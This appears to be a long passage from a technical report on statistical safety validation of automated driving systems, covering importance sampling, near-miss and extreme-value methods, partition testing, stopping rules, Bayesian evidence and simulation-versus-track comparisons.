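Metrics also help engineers find dangerous scenarios that nobody has recorded. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on such methods, published over four years. In a basic optimisation, software runs a concrete scenario in a simulator, computes the metric, changes the gap or the speeds, and keeps the changes that make the scenario more dangerous by that metric. If each simulation takes a lot of computing time, engineers can run a limited sample, fit a model that predicts the metric from the parameters, and search that model instead.

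Adaptive sampling searches for failures in stages. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods that includes comments from practitioners, describes a version called subset simulation. Suppose one in ten cut-ins leads to a TTC below 3 seconds, one in ten of those to a TTC below 1 second, and one in ten of those to a collision. The probability of a collision is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. At each stage, the software generates new scenarios similar to the most dangerous ones, so it can estimate each probability from a modest number of runs. The practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many parameters remain difficult.

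In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried two search methods on the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, which received a distorted estimate of that vehicle's position. They first drew the distortions at random from a noise model and saw no collisions in 2,000 runs. By the 3/n bound for failure-free tests, the collision rate under that noise model is at most about 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

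The first search method, adaptive stress testing, trains a program to choose the distortions. The program scores higher when the distortions are likely and the truck collides. If the truck avoids a collision, the program loses points in proportion to the smallest distance between the vehicles. This method caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the program had mostly learned one pattern of failure. The second method repeatedly keeps the 30% of distortion sequences that bring the vehicles closest together and trains a generative model on them. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far likelier under the noise model.

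The researchers also used required deceleration to sort the nine collisions. In four, avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which they treated as the truck's physical limit. They attributed the other five to the planning software, so a developer may be able to prevent those with better planning.

### From search results to risk

The 94.6% figure comes from a program that was looking for crashes, so it can't be read as a crash rate. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) makes the same objection to worst-case testing, which can identify a weakness without showing how often drivers will meet it. *TeraSim* (2025) says crash rates from hand-picked tests are unreliable for the same reason.

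Importance sampling solves this by testing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for the excess. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic (the operational profile) and g(x) its probability in the tests. Let I(x) be 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. With n scenarios drawn from g, the estimated crash probability is:

p = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

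Suppose 1% of real cut-ins have a very short gap, and testers raise that share to 50%. They run 1,000 tests, 500 of each kind, and see 25 crashes, all with short gaps. The raw crash rate of 2.5% is 50 times too high because the tests over-represent short gaps. Weighting each short-gap test by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 corrects for this and gives an estimate of 25 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0005, or one crash in 2,000 cut-ins.

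Estimating a probability of 0.0005 to within 20% at 95% confidence would take about 192,000 cut-ins drawn at their natural frequency. In this example, importance sampling needs about 3,700, provided that only short gaps cause crashes.

An ordinary cut-in has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which is 99 times the weight of a short-gap one, so a single crash among the ordinary cut-ins would raise the estimate from 0.05% to about 0.25%. Testers who concentrate on the wrong dangers may therefore get a low estimate until one unexpected crash multiplies it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports the same instability in estimates of rare language model failures.

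The tests must also include every situation where a crash can naturally happen. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) formally requires g(x) to be above zero wherever x can occur and lead to an accident. Even when this condition is met, *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that the estimate may not settle on an accurate value if the number of tests is strictly limited.

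Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied importance sampling to cut-ins. From 403,581 lane changes recorded by a project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, they selected the 173,692 in which the gap was closing and modelled the other car's speed, the gap and the TTC. An iterative search then found a more dangerous distribution that made crashes frequent while keeping the correction accurate. They report that 1,000 simulated miles contained challenges that would take 2 to 20 million miles to meet on the road. But the vehicle under test was also a computer model, and the result depends on how well the fitted curves describe the shortest gaps, of which there are few recordings.

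*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) later applied the same idea to each manoeuvre by the surrounding traffic, scoring it by multiplying how often drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. The simulator makes one nearby vehicle choose high-scoring manoeuvres more often, then weights the results to correct for this. To estimate the chance of a crash, the researchers use a model of human driving in place of the automated vehicle. If the software fails in situations that people handle easily, the simulator will not focus on those situations, and the rare crashes it finds there will have large weights.

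### Do near misses track crashes?

Importance sampling still requires counting crashes. Near misses are much more common, so engineers would like to count them instead. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions for doing so: near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Near misses between AI agents would have to meet the same conditions.

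Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, doubt that moderately low TTC values (about 1.0 to 2.5 seconds) meet this standard. Many events with a TTC under 1.5 seconds end safely, and the relation between near misses and crashes varies with the location, threshold and study design. They conclude that such metrics can rank situations by severity but cannot reliably estimate absolute risk.

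In the truck experiment, TTC fell below 1.5 seconds in 19 of the 300 runs with the generative model, and nine of those 19 ended in a collision. That share is higher than one would expect in ordinary traffic because the experiment distorted what the truck perceived.

The Google-led study by Li, Shahane and colleagues has much more data. They counted hard-braking events from vehicles using Android Auto and compared them with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Eighteen times as many segments had hard-braking events as had reported crashes. The researchers then fitted a negative binomial model, a standard method for crash counts that vary more than chance would predict. The model accounted for traffic volume, segment length, road type, ramps and the number of lanes.

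Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the relation was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but even a tiny effect can be significant in a sample this large.

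Extreme cases are easier to recognise. One stretch of Californian freeway, where two ramps lie about 100 metres apart, had more than 80 crashes in ten years. Its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the state's freeway average.

This is good evidence that hard braking can help to find dangerous roads, but much weaker evidence about automated vehicles, because the study compares places rather than drivers or software versions. It can't show that a car that brakes hard twice as often is more likely to crash. The braking data are also recent, while the crashes go back years, so the comparison can reflect only factors that stay fairly stable, such as road layout.

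### Extrapolating to collisions

Extreme value theory can be used to estimate an absolute crash rate from near misses, a problem similar to estimating the height of a flood larger than any on record. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested this approach against real crash counts at five intersections in Leeds.

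They took the lowest TTC from each conflict and reversed its sign, so that higher values mean more danger and zero means a collision. They then chose a threshold u, such as −1.1 seconds, and fitted a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the values above it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ. Extending it to zero gives the estimated crash probability:

R = (1 + ξ(0 − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

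The estimated probability of a crash is very sensitive to the shape parameter. With u = −0.8 and σ = 0.21, a shape of −0.15 gives 0.35% and a shape of −0.20 gives 0.08%. At −0.27 the curve ends before it reaches zero, so the estimate is 0%.

The researchers simulated each intersection for five separate hours with two kinds of virtual driver. One followed fixed rules, and the other was a machine-learning model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within the 95% confidence interval around the actual number of crashes per year:

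| Basis of the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Near misses of learned drivers, each hour fitted separately | 5 of 5 |
| Near misses of learned drivers, all hours combined | 3 of 5 |
| Near misses of rule-based drivers | 0 of 5 |
| Crashes of learned drivers, counted directly | 0 of 5 |

The last row shows why the extrapolation is attractive. Counting simulated crashes directly gave an estimate of 47,304 crashes a year at an intersection that actually had 2.67. The learned drivers' training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so they reproduced near misses realistically but not crashes.

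But five out of five is weaker evidence than it seems. One intersection averaged one crash a year, with a confidence interval of 0.21 to 2.92, so two predictions could differ by a factor of almost 14 and both count as correct. For that intersection, the method predicted 1.79 crashes a year when the researchers fitted each hour separately and 0.01 when they combined the hours. They also simulated only the morning peak and scaled it up to all 8,760 hours of the year.

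The theory requires that the conflicts be independent and come from the same distribution, and that the threshold be high enough for the curve to apply. It also requires that crashes lie on the same curve as near misses. Li, Cao and colleagues call the assumptions about the shape of the tail strong and hard to verify.

The last requirement is especially doubtful for automated vehicles. The Leeds study concerned human driving, in which many crashes may be near misses that went slightly worse, but software can fail differently. Kaul and colleagues describe a detector that missed a real vehicle in the lane ahead for about 16 seconds. A car that relied on it might keep safe distances for months, have few recorded near misses, and then drive into a vehicle it had not detected.

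## How much risk remains after every scenario category has been tested?

The fifth premise is that the test results bound the risk in operation. Passing the tests in every scenario category isn't enough to establish this, because the results don't show how often each category occurs, and a few tests per category can easily miss a failure that would appear in thousands of trips.

### From categories to one failure probability

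An operational design domain may include rain, and the operational profile adds how often it rains. Zhao and colleagues use the profile to define a probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the system fails in one scenario drawn at random from operation. The assessor chooses what counts as a failure, such as a crash or a near miss.

Let Op(x) be the probability of concrete scenario x in operation, and let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability θ is then:

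θ = Σ I(x) × Op(x)

With continuous parameters, an integral replaces the sum. Nobody can compute this directly, because that would require the result of every possible scenario, but engineers can split the sum by category. Within category i, the terms add up to the probability that a random scenario both belongs to the category and causes a failure. That equals the category's share of operation, Op_i, times the probability of failure within it, θ_i. Therefore:

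θ = Σ Op_i × θ_i

The categories must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that happens in operation. Scenarios in a traffic database often overlap, so engineers need a rule that assigns each overlapping case to one category.

An invented domain with three categories shows how the weights work:

| Category | Share of operation | Failure probability within the category | Failures per million scenarios |
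|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle braking | 80% | 0.001% | 8 |
| Cut-in | 19.9% | 0.01% | 19.9 |
| Lost cargo | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |

The total is about 78 failures per million scenarios, and the rarest category accounts for almost two-thirds of them. If testers ran the same number of tests in each category and simply counted failures, they would see a failure rate of about 1.7%, more than 200 times the rate in operation.

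### Full coverage with weak assurance

Suppose testers run 30 tests in each of 100 categories and the system passes all 3,000. Coverage is then 100%. For a single category with failure probability θ_i, the zero-failure bound comes from (1 − θ_i)^30 = 0.05, which gives θ_i ≈ 0.095. At 95% confidence, the system could still fail in up to 9.5% of the scenarios in any one category. If that category makes up half of operation, it alone could contribute 0.5 × 9.5%, or about 4.8%, to the overall failure probability, which is roughly one failure in every 21 scenarios.

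If the testers had instead drawn 3,000 scenarios at random from operation and seen no failures, the bound would have been about 0.1%. The difference arises because the category that made up half of operation received only 1% of the tests. With 1,500 tests, that category's bound would fall to 0.2% and its possible contribution to 0.1%.

Allocating tests in proportion to use therefore estimates overall risk well but is poor at finding rare dangers. A category with a 0.1% share, like the lost cargo, would receive three of the 3,000 tests.

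These bounds also assume that testers sample scenarios within each category in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. If testers choose difficult cases instead, they need to correct for this with importance sampling before estimating a rate.

The shares are estimates too. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken. Engineers estimate how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the system fails when it does, then multiply the two. The permitted chances of error in the two estimates add up, so 95% confidence in the product requires, for example, 97.5% confidence in each estimate.

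### Testing by category or at random

Long before automated driving, many software testers believed that one test from each subdomain, their equivalent of a scenario category, would reveal more than the same number of random inputs. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) found that the advantage was usually small.

Their simplest model has K subdomains that are equally common in use. In the case most favourable to testing by subdomain, the program fails on every input in one subdomain and nowhere else. One test per subdomain is then certain to find the failure. K random tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^K, about 37% for large K, so they still find it about 63% of the time. In a less extreme simulation that they re-examined, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 subdomains.

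Hamlet and Taylor objected most strongly to using such tests as evidence of reliability. It takes about 4.6 million successful random tests to show, at 99% confidence, that a program fails less than once in a million uses. One successful test in each of 100 subdomains supports only the claim that it fails less than about once in 25 uses.

These comparisons mostly measured the chance of finding at least one failure. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) instead models how reliable the program would be after developers had fixed what the tests found. Zhao and colleagues apply a simple version of this model to driving.

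The model has a single failure region, a set of scenarios in which the system fails and which one repair removes completely. Let q be the probability that a random scenario from operation falls in the region, and d the probability that a test chosen by category does. After t random tests, the fault has escaped detection with probability (1 − q)^t. The remaining failure probability is q if it escaped and zero if it didn't, so on average:

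Expected remaining risk after random testing = q(1 − q)^t

Expected remaining risk after testing by category = q(1 − d)^t

For q = 0.001 and t = 1,000, the results are:

| Method | Chance that the fault escapes | Expected remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 37% | 0.00037 |
| By category, d = 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.00000004 |
| By category, d = 0.0001 | 90% | 0.00090 |

Testing by category is better than random testing if d, the chance that a category test hits the fault, is greater than q, the chance that a random test does, and worse if d is smaller. If the two kinds of test differ in cost, the comparison is roughly between d times the number of category tests the budget allows and q times the number of random tests it allows. A category test that costs ten times as much as a random test therefore has to be more than ten times as likely to hit the fault to be the better choice.

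The value of d depends on where the fault lies and how testers divide their effort. Suppose they spread 1,000 tests evenly over 100 categories, ten in each, and the fault affects only one category. If that category makes up 0.2% of operation and the system fails in half of its scenarios, q is 0.001 and the ten tests miss the fault about 0.1% of the time. If the category makes up half of operation and the system fails in one in 500 of its scenarios, q is still 0.001, but the ten tests miss the fault 98% of the time. In both cases, 1,000 random tests would miss it 37% of the time.

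So neither method is better in general. Testing by category is good at finding faults concentrated in rare situations that someone has thought to list, while random testing is good at finding faults that only occasionally cause failures in common situations. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing like the discovery of species, notes that several later authors worked out conditions under which testing by category is generally more effective. One is proportional allocation, where each category receives tests in proportion to its share of operation. If testers also sample situations within each category as often as they occur in operation, testing by category is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures lie.

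The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that every repair works without creating new faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. To trust the repaired program as much as before, testers have to see it run for a long time without failing.

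### Many repairs, little improvement

Real systems have more than one fault. If the failure regions are separate and testers use one fixed way of choosing tests, the expected remaining risk is the sum of q_i(1 − d_i)^t over all regions. A method can then find many failures without removing much risk. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme case the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and repairing faults that rarely matter in use.

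In their example, a program has one large failure region, where q is 0.01, and five small ones, where q is 0.001 each. The program fails in 1.5% of uses, and the developer wants to reduce this to 1% or less. Each of six categories contains one of the regions and receives one test. That test has a 50% chance of hitting the category's region if the region is small, but only a 1% chance if it is the large one.

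This tester has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9% for someone who runs six random tests. But the random tester is more likely to reach the target (5.8% against 4.1%), because reaching it requires repairing either the large region or all five small ones. Testing by category still leaves a lower average risk (1.24% against 1.44%), so the better method depends on whether the developer cares more about average risk or reaching the target.

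Data from large IBM systems suggest that a system can have very many faults that rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put the share at about one third in what appear to be the same data. Repairing a thousand such faults would prevent only about one failure every five years.

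Littlewood and Strigini also describe the testing of a command and control system. Its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. This improvement by a factor of about 3.6 took almost 12 times as much total testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

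The argument against looking for rare faults is weaker when the fleet is large or the failures are severe. In a fleet of 8,000 vehicles running continuously, each fault that appears once in 5,000 years of operation would appear about 1.6 times a year. Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure, but a fault that kills someone once a year deserves repair even if it hardly changes the overall failure rate.

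Testing by category is worth continuing even where it cannot estimate risk, mainly because it can find rare failures. Hamlet and Taylor call it the only way to attack catastrophic failures that are too infrequent to show up in ordinary use before it is too late. Frankl and colleagues argue that random tests of an already very reliable system almost never fail, so only deliberate searching offers much hope of improving it further. But testers may search in the wrong places, and the search can't demonstrate how reliable the system has become.

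Hamlet and Taylor suggest choosing subdomains where testers have reason to expect failures, such as code with a history of problems or code that changed late in development. In their simulations, the advantage of testing by subdomain came much more from extra tests in failure-prone areas than from dividing the inputs neatly. For driving, this would favour testing a few well-founded suspicions about the software over covering a large catalogue of traffic events evenly.

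### When can testers stop?

Coverage offers an easy stopping rule, which is to stop at 100%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the rule should instead depend on how much residual risk the assessors will accept. ISO 21448 contains an example of such a rule for road tests. If A is the highest acceptable rate of a hazardous behaviour per kilometre, and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse than A, the required distance without the behaviour is:

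τ = −ln(α) / A

At α = 0.05, this is the same 3/A as the zero-failure bound. In the version of the rule that Betschinske and colleagues analyse, the system fails the test if the behaviour occurs even once before the end. If the behaviour is potentially severe enough, developers then have to modify the system and start a new test. They can't extend the old one, because that would raise the chance of accepting an unsafe system above α.

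Safe systems also fail this test fairly often. If a system's true rate is one tenth of A, the expected number of occurrences over the distance is 0.3, so the system has a 26% chance of at least one. Allowing a few occurrences from the start makes safe systems less likely to fail, but it requires a longer distance.

Two recent proposals define stopping rules for scenario tests. *WM-Cov* (2026), which is about learned simulators that react to the vehicle, suggests stopping when three quantities have become small over a recent window of tests: the growth in coverage, the number of newly discovered types of valid failure, and the width of the uncertainty interval around the failure probability. Required bins must also have no unresolved gaps, and the share of results caused by simulator errors must stay below a threshold.

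*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires engineers to test each cell of the scenario space they track until half the width of its Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, falls below a chosen value. If the system never fails and the chosen value is one percentage point, this takes about 190 tests per cell at 95% confidence, or 19,000 for 100 cells. The true failure probability in each cell could still be as high as 2%.

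Both proposals are better than stopping at a coverage percentage because they also track uncertainty about failures. But the user sets their tolerances, and someone still has to connect those tolerances to an acceptable rate of harm. A search can also stop finding new failures because the simulator keeps generating similar scenarios.

### Adding prior evidence

The bounds so far assume no knowledge of the system before the test. Developers usually know something, for example that a simple backup system can stop the car if the main software fails. A Bayesian calculation combines such prior evidence with the test results. It normally requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and people often choose one for mathematical convenience. When a test produces no failures, that choice can largely determine the result.

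Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value, rather than a complete prior distribution. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior distribution consistent with that belief gives after the test.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to Kalra and Paddock's question of how many fatality-free miles would show that a vehicle is as safe as human drivers. Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be a design goal 100 times lower. The assessor believes with probability c₀ that the vehicle meets the goal. The worst case puts that belief exactly at ε and all the remaining doubt just above p, where an unacceptable vehicle is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n fatality-free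 miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is:

C = c₀(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c₀(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c₀)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With c₀ = 0.9, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles instead of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, because the test only has to reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%. With c₀ = 0.1, the doubt starts at 90% and the requirement rises to 476 million miles. This calculation never supports a rate below ε, however many miles the vehicle drives, because the assessor's stated prior belief gives no reason to expect one.

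The advantage disappears if someone dies during the test. After one death, the method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, even with c₀ = 0.9, while a Bayesian calculation that starts with a flat distribution needs 1.15 billion.

The conclusion then depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that it could come from verifying the backup systems, from simulation, and from the record of similar systems. Passing scenario tests can therefore also support the prior belief, provided that the simulated results hold in reality.

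Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical that such evidence can support extreme claims. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, they would put the chance of success in the next project at 11/12, or about 92%. That is close to the 90% in the example, but it requires that the earlier products were similar to the new one and that each is known to have met a goal as demanding as ε. There are few such products for a first generation of driverless cars.

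Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including Bayesian statistics, scenario-based testing, simulated driving and extreme value theory. They concluded that none can fully replace road testing, though they call their ratings subjective.

### When use or software changes

Each of these bounds applies to a particular system in a particular pattern of use. In the three-category example, if lost cargo rises from 0.1% to 0.2% of operation and cut-ins fall by the same amount, the failure probability rises from 78 to about 128 per million scenarios, even though the software and its performance in each category are unchanged.

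Developers often have only a rough idea of the profile before release. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) warns that a test plan that is optimal for one profile may do quite badly for another. One response is to report the uncertainty, as *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) does by giving an interval, rather than a single number, for how closely the mix of weather, road types and other features in a test suite matches the mix expected in use. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) prepares for change by allocating additional tests to the parts of the profile most sensitive to it.

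Old evidence keeps some of its value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle tested in winter that will now drive in the same city in summer. In its invented example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under a conservative calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already tested, the winter evidence raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, and further winter tests add very little. The assessor's 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous is a judgement, since a lower share of adverse scenarios doesn't show how the software handles summer glare.

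A software update raises the same problem. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how many new miles are necessary if version A has driven 69 million fatality-free miles and the developer believes that version B is no worse. The target is again 95% confidence that B is as safe as a human driver:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further fatality-free miles for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
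| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that version A needed from scratch. The assessment of A started with 90% confidence that it met the design goal, whereas the only prior belief about B is that it is probably no worse than A. If developers can justify the original 90% for B, for example by verifying its backup systems again, they may do better to assess it afresh.

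More miles with the old version don't always help either, because beyond a certain point a longer clean record for A increases the number of miles B needs. In the worst case the method considers, A has a long clean record because it is nearly perfect, and B is one of the updates that made things worse.

Frequent updates can therefore prevent any version from driving enough miles to provide the evidence. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, even 8,000 robotaxis would take about five weeks to cover 170 million miles. If the developer released a significant update every month, each version would be replaced before it had driven that far.

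## Do failures found in simulation match failures of the real vehicle?

The calculations of remaining risk use simulator results, so they are justified only if the real vehicle would crash or pass in the same scenarios as the simulated one. This is the fourth premise of a scenario coverage argument. Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between what happens in a simulation and in its real counterpart.

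*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that differences between simulation and reality can make a test result wrong. False confidence arises when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, which can put a dangerous vehicle on the road. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur in reality, so engineers waste time on it.

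Suppose engineers run the same 1,000 scenarios in a simulator and on a track, with these invented results:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 14 (false alarms) |
| Passes in simulation | 4 (false confidence) | 976 |

The simulation and the real vehicle give the same result in 982 of 1,000 scenarios, or 98.2%. But the simulator misses four of the ten real failures, and 14 of the 20 failures it reports are false alarms. A useless simulator in which the car never failed would have a higher agreement rate, 99%. Percentage agreement is therefore a poor measure when failures are rare. Lambertenghi, Weissl and their co-authors want future benchmarks to report all four numbers.

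### Images, dynamics and verdicts

A simulator can be faithful in some respects and not in others. Its camera images may look like real ones, its cars may brake and turn like real ones, and its tests may end in the same verdicts as real tests. The fourth premise requires only that the verdicts match, so realistic images and vehicle motion matter to the extent that they affect the verdicts.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues examined 235 studies of the reality gap in driving, selected from 4,195 publications. They found 76% of the studies try to reduce the gap, for example by making simulated images more realistic, and 94% report some procedure for measuring the gap or validating the improvement. They sort the main metrics into four families, which cover sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used metrics from more than one family, and only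 three used all four. Sensor comparisons appeared in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34. Just eight studies reported how often the system passed or failed, or how often it had to hand over control.

Even the 61 studies may not show which discrepancies change a test result. To do that, a discrepancy has to alter the system's behaviour, and the altered behaviour has to change the result. A study can measure both image quality and collision rates without testing whether one affects the other. The reviewers did not record how many studies tested these links, so some may have done so.

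Whether a discrepancy matters also depends on the scenario. If a simulator omits a 0.1-second delay in the brakes, a real car moving at 20 metres per second will travel two metres further than the simulated one before it starts to slow down. If the simulated car stopped ten metres short of a pedestrian, the real car would still stop in time, but if it stopped one metre short, the real car would hit the pedestrian. Similarly, a large improvement in image quality may not change the car's behaviour.

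Recorded data can't always close this gap in the evidence. Researchers can use recorded camera images to check whether a detector finds the same pedestrian in real and simulated scenes, but a recording can't show what the camera would have seen if the car had braked earlier. Testing that requires driving a physical vehicle. Of the 235 studies, 55 used a reference for comparison that was real in every part of the set-up that the reviewers tracked, and 50 of those included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it may miss unpublished comparisons by car makers.

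### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

The most direct check is to run matching tests in a simulator and on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a Lincoln saloon running Apollo, an open-source driving system. They first built a detailed simulation of a test site in Concord, California, from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on.

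They ran 1,294 versions in the simulator, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. A test counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, and 2% of the tests did. The researchers then chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian:

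| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one collision, and 93.3% of the runs of cases that were safe in simulation were also safe. This is good evidence that simulation can help testers choose what to try on a track. Both cases that failed in simulation also produced unsafe runs on the track, and testers choosing at random would rarely have found such cases if they are as uncommon there as in the simulator.

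The evidence that a simulated pass can be trusted is much weaker. Of the 15 track runs that had passed in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe and one was unsafe. The true share of unsafe runs could be as high as about 28% at 95% confidence, even if the runs were independent, and they were not, because they repeated only five cases. Passes are also far more common than failures. If the track percentages held for all simulated tests, 1,000 tests would include 20 simulated failures, of which about 12 would be unsafe in reality, and 980 simulated passes, of which about 65 would be unsafe. Most of the unsafe tests would then be ones that the car had passed in simulation. This probably overstates the problem, since the researchers deliberately chose many marginal cases.

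A single track run can also mislead. In one marginal case, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one of its three track runs. In another case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. The case that led to the collision was safe in two of its four runs. A simulated failure that looks like a false alarm after one track run may therefore be a real danger that appears in half of the runs.

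Some of this variation came from the experiment, because someone had to start the platform by hand when a timer ran out. To separate this from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again using their actual timings, five times each. They compared the car's paths by their largest deviation in space or time, counting one metre or one second as 1. Real and simulated paths differed by about 5 to 11. The five simulations of each run should have been identical but differed from one another by about 1 to 4, which the researchers traced to Apollo or its connection to the simulator. They concluded that the simulation was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

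The researchers also replayed the six unsafe runs to look for causes. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The researchers attributed the other four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding and overtaking. The experiment used a 2019 version of Apollo, so these faults are weak evidence about current systems. The time and labor needed for such comparisons are a more lasting problem. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and roughly 25 runs took another half day.

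### Hundreds of tests on a small car

Small-scale vehicles make it cheaper to compare many simulated tests with real ones. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. They tested three neural networks that steer from camera images. All three could drive 50 laps without leaving the road, both in the simulator and in reality, so they made the task harder by altering the images as the car drove.

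They applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five levels of severity. They also tried adversarial attacks, which are small patterns designed to make a network steer the wrong way. This gave 321 pairs of tests, or 642 laps in total. Each lap received a severity score based on how early the car left the road and whether it managed to return:

| Comparison of severity scores | Corrupted images | Adversarial attacks |
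|---|---|---|
| Same in both | 165 (58%) | 20 (56%) |
| Worse in simulation | 44 (15%) | 16 (44%) |
| Worse in reality | 76 (27%) | 0 |

The simulator's errors depended on the type of test. Corrupted images more often caused worse driving in reality than in simulation, which suggests that simulated tests can give false confidence. With changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, for example, the cars completed 18 of 45 laps without leaving the road in the simulator but only 7 of 45 in reality. Adversarial attacks caused more failures in simulation. One network failed under 8 of 12 attacks in the simulator but under none on the physical track. The researchers suggest that noise in real images weakens the attacks.

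In laps without altered images, the steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and in reality, but the simulated and real cars took different paths, and the real cars made sharper and more frequent corrections. Comparing only the steering angles would therefore have made the simulator seem accurate.

The tests that the car passed in simulation matter most for a scenario coverage argument. The researchers followed up 86 of these, and the real car failed 25 (29%). In 21 of those failures, it left the track and could not return. The researchers then tried to predict which simulated passes would fail on the real car, using the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. Repeating only the half of the tests with the highest uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 failures with about 13 fewer hours of physical testing, but the four it missed were serious.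 That may be acceptable for deciding what to test first, but not for treating the untested half as safe.

The experiment's percentages are hard to interpret because Stocco and colleagues trained separate copies of each network, one on simulated images and one on real images. Some of the differences between the simulated and real results may therefore come from the training rather than the simulator. A car maker would instead want to test the same software that will drive the real vehicle.

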